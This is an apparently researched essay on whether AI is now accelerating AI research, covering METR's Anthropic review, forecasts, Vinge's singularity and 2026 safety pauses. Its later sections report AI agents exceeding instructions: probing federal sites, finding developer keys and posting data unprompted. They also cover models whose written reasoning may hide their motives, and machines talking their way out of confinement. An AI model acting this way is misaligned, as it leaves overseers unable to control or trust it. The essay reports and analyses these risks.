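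Outsiders also cannot check most of the argument. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information might speed up other developers. Halfway through the review, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment. It disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

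The index is limited because it rests on tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's models are now close to full marks on many of the tests. Epoch AI similarly warns that the 2024 acceleration may be confined to fields such as programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, which makes it possible to train models on them. METR is accordingly unsure of its own estimate and would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

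Even so, the estimate is higher than most people had expected. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In a public report in August, Anthropic had described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold, according to Brinsa. In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below twofold and thought it plausible that the speed-up had exceeded that.

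### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It is confident that the cause was not faster growth in the computing power used for training. It thinks other factors contributed in late 2025, when the pace first picked up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

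If AI has doubled the pace, it must have made the researchers far more than twice as productive. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why in three steps. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Models improve because companies use more computing power for training and because researchers find better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, the better methods must supply the whole increase, so they have to arrive about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra allows for uncertainty by using 2 to 3.
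2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments has not changed, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase between four- and ninefold.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months, Cotra estimates, it would have to be about tenfold.

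Anthropic's staff informally put the gain at about twelvefold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because developers in METR's trial badly misjudged their own speed. A tenfold gain is also hard to reconcile with the 26 per cent of R&D work that AI completed with little supervision in August. Even if that work took people no time, they would have to do the other 74 per cent more than seven times as fast. AI can help with that part too, and the company had newer models by October, but these measurements do not show a speedup that large.

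The second of Cotra's steps leaves out something that may resolve the difficulty. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* computing power, which is a different thing. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

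software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (R&D computing power)^0.45

Doubling the rate of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if computing power stays fixed, but only twice as much if computing power also doubles. Once Tadepalli accounts for the extra computing power, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

Tadepalli infers the extra computing power from Anthropic's incentives, and the true amount is not public. AI is also arguably partly responsible for it, since the company would have had less reason to buy the chips without better AI. But whether the acceleration came from AI labour or extra chips matters a great deal for an intelligence explosion, because AI labour can multiply as fast as software improves, while more experiments need more chips, which factories have to make. If extra chips produced half of the acceleration, the software loop on its own is much weaker than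 a doubling suggests.

METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers spoke of "signs of life". In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

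### Forecasts built on the measurements

METR's estimate quickly changed people's forecasts. On 10 November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. Before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast gave such AI only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

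The forecast's main evidence is METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so the forecast is an interpretation of that finding and not separate confirmation of it. If Tadepalli is right about the chips, the forecast has less support.

Cotra's extrapolation implies even faster progress. If each gain in research speed brings the next one sooner, superintelligence could follow within a year. Cotra calls the extrapolation naive. It starts from a single doubling of research speed and assumes that nothing will slow the next few doublings.

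Mowshowitz quotes a similar projection by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027 and has almost fully automated it by the end of that year. Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's figures for the share of work that AI does. That share grew 26-fold in five months, but it is already more than a quarter, so it cannot even quadruple from here. Early growth is a poor guide to how long the last part of the work will take to automate, and by Amdahl's law that part limits the overall speed-up.

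Chan and colleagues give more weight to bottlenecks. They judge that the productivity gains have not yet reached the level an explosion requires but are probably approaching it. They add that, under some tentative extrapolations, AI would by mid-2028 be completing research projects that take people months. They also calculate that, if returns to research stayed at recent estimates and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks.

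### What AI researchers expected

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers at leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then gradually takes over research.

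After that point they disagreed about how fast progress would be. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. The company researchers know more about what their systems can do, but they also have more reason to believe in the project. The interviews cannot show which of these explains the difference.

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, but only about one in seven took part. They found some of the invitees by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and others through personal recommendations, which probably favoured people who took the idea seriously. The definition they read out may also have made the question unclear. It described AI that builds its successor "faster and better than the last time" and called the result exponential growth, although generations that arrive ever faster would produce faster-than-exponential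 growth.

The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before the acceleration that METR measured, so they are best read as a record of what researchers expected. The first stage the researchers described has largely happened. One participant hoped for a tool that would make coding five times as fast. Less than a year later, AI wrote most of the code at Anthropic.

### Naam's and Erdil's doubts

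Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that large numbers of agents increase speed more than ability, and his argument applies to OpenAI's figures. An organisation whose agents work 3.1 days for each human day has not quadrupled its research staff if the agents all get stuck on the same problems. The argument is weaker against *TasteVal* and METR's index, which measure how good the models themselves have become, and strongest against forecasts that treat a million copies of an AI researcher as a million researchers.

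In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026, the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

Erdil had set out the reasoning in a 2025 interview with Patel. He argued that software cannot get far ahead of hardware, because algorithms have improved alongside rapid growth in computing power and researchers need that power to find out which ideas work. He also argued that automating a whole economy requires many abilities that AI research does not. Tadepalli's analysis supports the first argument, since it attributes a large part of the acceleration to chips. *TasteVal* counts against that argument to the extent that AI can learn more from each experiment.

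The AI Futures Project's lowest figure is less than twice Erdil's, though it applies to a date a year earlier. Both would regard superhuman AI by the end of the decade as a serious possibility. They disagree mainly about whether AI research can accelerate without a matching increase in chips, and Anthropic redacted the evidence most directly relevant to that question.

### Acceleration outside the laboratories

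Mathematics has sped up, as the computer-checked proofs of 2026 show. It is also the field most like AI research, with fast, reliable checks and nothing to wait for. Chan and colleagues warn that even generally superhuman AI might not greatly speed up technology in other fields, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

If AI were transforming the whole economy, the effects should eventually appear in economic statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus worked out what to look for. He asked whether cheap information technology could push growth ever higher, and found that it depends on how easily information can replace other things.

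One group of tests concerns what people buy. For cheaper computing to speed up overall growth, people would have to spend a growing share of their money on it as its price falls. John Quiggin had raised the question of whether they would. Otherwise, slow-growing parts of the economy, such as care and housing, come to dominate spending and hold down overall growth.

The other group concerns production. If computers can easily replace workers, companies will use more and more computers, owners of capital will receive a rising share of national income, and productivity growth should accelerate. If production needs both computers and workers, a shortage of workers will make growth level off even when computing is cheap.

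Most of Nordhaus's tests gave evidence against an approaching singularity. Productivity growth had not accelerated. Some measures, such as capital's share of income, were moving toward the levels a singularity implies, but at their recent rates they would have taken around a century to get there.

Nordhaus's data end before the current AI systems, so his results don't rule out a later change. There is still no sign of one in world output, which takes more than twenty years to double. That means it grows by less than 3.5 per cent a year, no faster than in the decades after 1945. Chan and colleagues note that AI companies are deploying more capital, relative to the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. But building data centres raises measured output whether or not the AI inside them makes anyone more productive. A better sign would be rising productivity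 in industries that use AI but don't build it.

The absence of an economic boom is weak evidence against acceleration in the laboratories, because METR's index has risen faster for only a year and businesses have often taken decades to reorganise around a new technology. The lack of a boom is much stronger evidence against the claim that all of human life has already sped up.

### Claims that the singularity has begun

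Sam Altman's remark in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity" is the best-known recent claim of this kind. The remark alone does not show which meaning of "singularity" he intended, and the evidence supports the claim much better under some meanings than others.

Altman is right in Yudkowsky's modest sense of accelerating change, but the same claim would have been true in 2006 or 1960. METR estimates that a given gain in capability at Anthropic now takes about half as long as it did before, which makes the claim somewhat stronger for AI itself. Kurzweil's sense requires change so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. That may come, but the economy is still growing at its old rate, which suggests that it has not arrived.

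Vinge's sense of "singularity" requires minds that surpass human ones. Opus 5.5 surpassed experts at choosing experiments on eight tasks, and other systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But the same generation of agents failed three times out of four at writing software to run models, and people at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed defended the word in this sense, as an event horizon beyond a rapidly self-improving system, and spoke of it as still ahead.

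The intelligence explosion is the meaning of "singularity" closest to the laboratory evidence. AI now helps make better AI, so the feedback loop that Good described exists. An explosion also requires each improvement to produce more than one further improvement of similar size. The best available judgement, from Chan and colleagues, is that this had not yet happened in 2026. Someone who says that the singularity has begun may reasonably mean that the loop exists, but its effects could still diminish with each round instead of growing.

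None of the measurements comes anywhere near the pace in Kelly's five-minutes sentence. The next table compares their doubling times with five minutes.

| Quantity | Doubling time | Speed-up needed to double in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Median OpenAI researcher's use of AI, August to October 2026 | about 1 month | 9,000-fold |
| Efficiency in choosing experiments (*TasteVal*) | about 3 months | 26,000-fold |
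| Length of task AI can complete (METR) | 4 to 7 months | 35,000- to 61,000-fold |
| World economic output | over 20 years | over 2.1 million-fold |

Spending on AI is the fastest-growing of these figures, but it cannot keep doubling every month for long. Even if progress were ten times as fast as today's, as in the scenario Chan and colleagues calculate, five minutes would bring only as much progress as fifty minutes do now.

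If METR's doubling of pace were repeated every year, a quantity that initially doubled every three months would grow a millionfold in a little more than two years. It would still take about twenty days to double at that point, and its doubling time would fall below five minutes almost fifteen years from the start.

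## Whether people could foresee or steer runaway progress

So far, people can follow the acceleration of AI research well enough to measure it. Vinge expected them to lose that ability once minds better than human ones took over the work. If he was right, people would have to make the important decisions before then, without knowing where those decisions would lead. How bad that would be depends on how much anyone can foresee about such minds and how long the change takes.

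### The wall across the future

Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out in detail what technology could do. Vinge wrote in 1993 that they could once set their wildest ideas millions of years ahead, but that more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". Careful extrapolation now led to a near future they could not know. Even interplanetary empires now seemed to belong to an age after humans, as galactic ones once had.

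A novelist can describe a faster spaceship without knowing how to build it, but can't write down the plan of a character cleverer than anyone alive without thinking of it first. In a 2008 interview that Orban reproduces in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge compared people to a goldfish, which could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon.

Vinge also doubted that the ideas people use to predict one another would still apply. People assume that everyone has one body, one memory and a fairly stable set of interests. Vinge expected superhuman minds to exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and to copy, merge and divide parts of themselves. It would then be hard to say whose interests a prediction was about.

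The period before the singularity is easier to predict than the period after it. In notes for a talk at an AI conference, Vinge (2010) wrote that people still knew no more about the world after the singularity, but perhaps knew more about the run-up. He had some success predicting the run-up himself. In 1998 he suggested watching how programmers built large systems. If they kept to exact, step-by-step engineering, he expected software to become unmanageable and no singularity to follow. If they turned to less predictable methods borrowed from biology, he thought the singularity was probably coming, and that within ten or fifteen years people might describe the most powerful systems in animal terms. Modern AI fits the second case fairly well, because engineers train neural networks instead of writing out their behaviour line by line.

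### What the critics thought they could predict

Hanson invited 34 people to the 1998 debate, and 13 sent comments. They objected most often to Vinge's claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. Vinge was used to a different objection, that machines would never match people.

Hanson thought the goldfish was a poor comparison. A goldfish does not understand people because it cannot think abstractly about anything, whereas people can think abstractly, and groups of them understand things that no single member does. He expected the future to become gradually harder to foresee the further ahead people looked, as it always has, with no sharp cutoff.

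Hal Finney, who joined the open discussion afterwards, pointed out that even insects predict some human behaviour. A butterfly knows nothing about people's plans, but it avoids large animals, which helps it when a person tries to catch it.

The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that, to be useful, a prediction only has to show that some futures are more likely than others. The laws of physics already rule some out. For example, no mind, however clever, is likely to send a signal faster than light. People may discover further limits without any new physics. In 1982 physicists showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using principles they had known since the 1920s.

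Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a considerable fraction of the speed of light. If several such minds competed, he thought part of their behaviour would be predictable from economic reasoning. Someone who understood none of their thoughts could also use selection to predict which kinds of mind would become common. If 500 minds each make one copy of themselves a year, the copies do the same, and another 500 minds never copy themselves, then after ten years there are 512,000 of the first kind and still 500 of the second.

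However, the prediction assumes that copies of the minds resemble their originals and that nobody stops the copying. Hanson had derived such predictions mathematically in a paper, and Clemmensen (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, objected that its assumptions about the structure and motives of superhuman minds were reasonable but unsupported. Bostrom suspected that a single mind might take control of everything, which would leave no competitors to select among.

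Predictions based on physics are safer, but they leave out most of what people would want to know. For example, the speed of light limits how far a superintelligence could travel in a year, but knowing that limit doesn't help predict whether anyone on Earth would survive.

Bostrom also pointed out that if, as Vinge held, nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody would have a reason to prefer one way of bringing it about to another. But he thought a superintelligence would have the values its makers gave it unless they made a serious mistake, so people could predict a good deal by asking who would build it and what they wanted.

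Vinge still intuitively favoured the strong claim, but he was prepared to defend a milder one, that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. He had also begun to find a more familiar kind of superhuman mind plausible, one whose conscious part might be little deeper than a person's but whose intuition drew on vastly more information.

That mostly satisfied Hanson, who then saw timing as the main disagreement. Most thoughtful people would accept that their descendants might become unimaginable over a billion years. Vinge thought this was likely within a few years of the first superhuman machine, and Hanson saw no adequate argument that it would happen so fast.

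### Playing against a better chess player

Yudkowsky had used Deep Blue to show that nobody can foresee a stronger player's moves without playing as well. But an amateur who sits down against a good chess program can still be almost certain of losing. Chess ratings put numbers on such expectations. If the stronger player's rating is D points higher, the weaker player can expect this share of the points:

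1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

A player rated 400 points below an opponent is expected to score one point in eleven games, and a player rated 800 points below is expected to score one in 101. The ratings come entirely from the results of earlier games, so the forecast requires no knowledge of openings or tactics.

Predicting the result of a game requires knowing the stronger player's goal. If a teacher has set a chess program to let beginners win, its skill makes a loss as certain as a win would otherwise be. The rules matter too, because a chess program can win only by moving pieces. A superhuman mind acting in the world would be limited only by the laws of physics, and people might be wrong about its goals.

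The example therefore supports Vinge's view that people can't foresee the details, and his critics' view that they can foresee the outcome if they know the goal. Foreseeing the outcome is not reassuring, because an amateur who expects to lose still doesn't know which attack to defend against. The amateur has more influence before the game, when it is still possible to choose the program's goal or decline to play.

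### Why speed is dangerous in itself

Fast progress would be risky even if every machine did what its makers intended. People usually make a technology safe by trial and error, with engineers or legislators making changes after someone notices a problem. Each round of changes takes time, so the faster a technology advances, the fewer rounds people get before a mistake becomes too large to correct.

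In notes for a conference talk, Vinge (2005) distinguished two possible speeds for the transition. A soft takeoff takes years, and people might disagree even about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff takes perhaps less than 100 hours and has no obvious precursors. Vinge saw many reasons to be hopeful about a soft takeoff but found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one, which he compared to an avalanche or an earthquake.

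Recent examples show how long people take to respond. According to the news site TensorFeed, California's SB 53, the first American law on the safety of the most advanced AI, took effect on 1 January 2026. That was 94 days after the governor signed it, not counting the time legislators took to write and pass it. METR's study of Anthropic lasted 78 days. PulseAugur's *OpenAI to allow US government pre-release review of AI models* describes a voluntary 30-day period for assessing a new model's hacking abilities before its release. By contrast, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

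The table shows how many of each could take place one after another in transitions of different lengths.

| Response | Time needed | In three years | In 100 hours | In five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's law, from signature to effect | 94 days | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Outside study of one AI company | 78 days | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Government review of one model | 30 days | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Stopping a model after an order to halt | 35 seconds | 2.7 million | 10,285 | 8 |

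In a hard takeoff, only the emergency stop would be fast enough, but it begins only when someone gives the order, and noticing the problem can take much longer than the stop itself. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that on 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed it was reviewing several incidents from the summer, in which its agents had been searching federal websites and had gone beyond their instructions.

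Delays matter in a soft takeoff too. An ability that doubles every four months grows by about a fifth during a 30-day review. If it doubled every week, it would grow almost twentyfold, and the model under review would be far behind the developer's newest by the end.

Vinge imagined several ways a hard takeoff might start, including an innocent experiment and a marketing success. He most feared an arms race between two states that each believe the first to build a superintelligence will win for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology, and in the final hours of the race both take enormous risks. He thought this might cause human extinction.

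The present acceleration looks more like a soft takeoff, since people have been measuring it for months and companies still need time to train each new model. But Vinge's hard takeoff would give no obvious warning, so the lack of a warning now is only weak evidence that it will not happen.

### "Docile enough"

Good claimed that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is nearly circular, because people could trust the machine's answer only if it was already docile.

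Vinge thought that Good had passed over the most disturbing consequence of his argument, which was that a superhuman machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining such machines or building rules into them. Vinge expected a fast mind to talk its way out. He thought rules might work, but he expected rules strict enough to be safe to make a machine clearly less capable, so competition would favour the more dangerous versions.

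The comparison with rabbits leaves out that rabbits did not design people. In the 1998 debate, Bostrom replied that intelligence alone does not make a mind rebel, and that the urge to rebel, if it is general at all, is part of human psychology. A machine could be far more capable than its makers and still want what they meant it to want. This is a good answer to the claim that docility is impossible, but it assumes that the makers can give the machine the right goals and check that they succeeded.

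People cannot yet reliably foresee or steer runaway progress. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, AI agents found developer keys for access to government data at the Department of Education, but gathered only public information. In another, they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. Sam Altman has said that the company's unreleased models show "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI warned that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its motives accurately, so people cannot simply read it to find out whether the model is docile.

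The incidents show that systems much weaker than Good's machine sometimes exceed their instructions. The incidents did little harm, and they are not evidence that the agents had hostile goals.

There is also some evidence for Vinge's point that safety puts a machine at a disadvantage. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports how much computing power one precaution uses. A rival that did without it would have a fifth to a quarter more computing power for everything else. That advantage is real but much smaller than the one Vinge had in mind when he called a safe machine "clearly inferior".

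### Merging with the machines

Kurzweil hopes to avoid the problem of control by having people merge with their machines. If the superintelligence consists partly of people, there is no separate master or servant. Vinge liked a similar idea. He thought researchers with enhanced minds could keep up for longer as progress accelerated. This might not slow the transition, but it would let someone think about what was happening.

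Vinge had hoped to find this route clearly safer, but admitted that he had not. One early reader of his 1993 paper warned that enhancing individuals would create a sinister elite. His friend Mike Gannis later argued that human brains carry millions of years of "bloody baggage" from evolution, whereas designers could leave such instincts out of a machine. Vinge accepted the danger and suggested doing the research in public and letting as many people as possible benefit, since secret military work would go ahead anyway.

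Kurzweil's version also has a timing problem. On his schedule, human-level AI arrives several years before the nanotechnology for linking brains to computers, so people would first have to live alongside machines at least as capable as themselves. Doctors would also have to test the implants on living people, which is slow. Merging could help to steer a soft takeoff that lasted long enough, but it would come too late in a hard takeoff.

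### Is it unavoidable?

Vinge wrote in 1993 that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He believed progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so a law against it would only ensure that someone else made it first.

The argument works well for a company or country acting alone. Suppose two companies would both prefer a slow, careful race to a fast one. Each still does better by going fast, whatever the other does, so both go fast even though they would be better off if neither did. An agreement could change this if each company could check that the other was keeping to it. Vinge did not explain why governments that were all terrified could not reach such an agreement.

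Fisher and Severini add that believing superhuman AI will be built helps to bring it about. If developers are convinced that somebody will build it, each has a reason to be first. Vinge was even bolder in his 1983 column, claiming to be more certain that the singularity would come than of how it would happen. But a prediction about competition should depend on who is competing and what they can build.

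There were several attempts to slow down in 2026. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its development for two weeks, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes as the company's first pause over safety. OpenAI had concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, the level at which its own policy required a pause. It also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

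On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

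These events count against the strongest form of Vinge's claim. A leading company stopped its most valuable work twice in one summer and autumn, knowing its rivals could continue. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slowdown. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about the dangers of AI.

But the September pause lasted only eleven days, which is between a twentieth and a tenth of the time METR's measure of task length has been taking to double. The "Critical" rating did not delay Astra for long either. By 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described the safeguards for its release. Anthropic argued in August that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and Axios noted of the two companies that "neither is stopping". The September commitments have no legal force, so a company that broke them would risk its reputation and perhaps the government's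 goodwill.

Trump gave almost exactly Vinge's reason for not going further. Condon quotes him as saying the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because "we're leading China by a lot".

The faster progress is, the more a rival also gains during a pause of fixed length. If a rival's abilities double every four months, they grow by 6 per cent during an eleven-day pause. If they double every week, they nearly triple. Companies would therefore be most reluctant to pause when progress was fastest, which is also when they would most need the time.

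OpenAI has accepted part of Vinge's reasoning and tried to work around the rest. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published while its models were still on hold, OpenAI said that developers should have to document the safety of each major training run before continuing it. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a later plan for all developers to stop at the same thresholds until they can show that their safeguards work. OpenAI says a company that holds back alone can lose ground. The plan includes a common measure of progress, which would make cheating easier to detect, but leaves the first threshold undecided.

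The record so far therefore shows that competitors can delay but find it hard to do so for long without rules that bind everyone. Nobody has yet tried such rules, so the record cannot show that the singularity is unavoidable. Vinge thought people might be able to steer it. He compared it to an avalanche that people start, and wrote that they have "the freedom to establish initial conditions", even if the right nudge is hard to identify.

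### Five minutes or several years

Taken literally, Kelly's "five minutes" would give an operator time to press a stop button, but nobody would have time to study the problem, consult a government or negotiate with a rival. The outcome would depend on what people had done beforehand.

Even then, there might be some warning before the five minutes. If each doubling takes half as long as the last, the time left at the start of any doubling is twice that doubling's length. At the start of a doubling that takes a month, two months remain, which is already too short for a law that needs 94 days to take effect. People who understood the pattern would have time to act only if they started while progress still seemed manageable.

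The "five minutes" quotation is a poor guide to policy if the transition takes months or years. Readers who believe it may conclude that nothing can be done, or that any delay now would be fatal. A three-year transition would leave time for dozens of model reviews and several new laws, but also for rivals to catch up and governments to start an arms race. A slower transition therefore gives people more chances to steer it but doesn't ensure that they steer it well.

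Kelly expected life to seem ordinary throughout, and people to recognise the change only afterwards. His view is closer than it looks to Vinge's soft takeoff, since people might also dispute when that began and ended. Kelly's view implies a different danger, however, because people would have plenty of time to act but might not see any reason to.

The events of 2026 fit Kelly's expectation only in part. Daily life has remained ordinary for most people, but those closest to the technology have noticed a change, measured it and twice stopped work because of it. OpenAI halted its models in September. The news came out on the 25th or 26th, when the pause was about half over, according to the company's dates.
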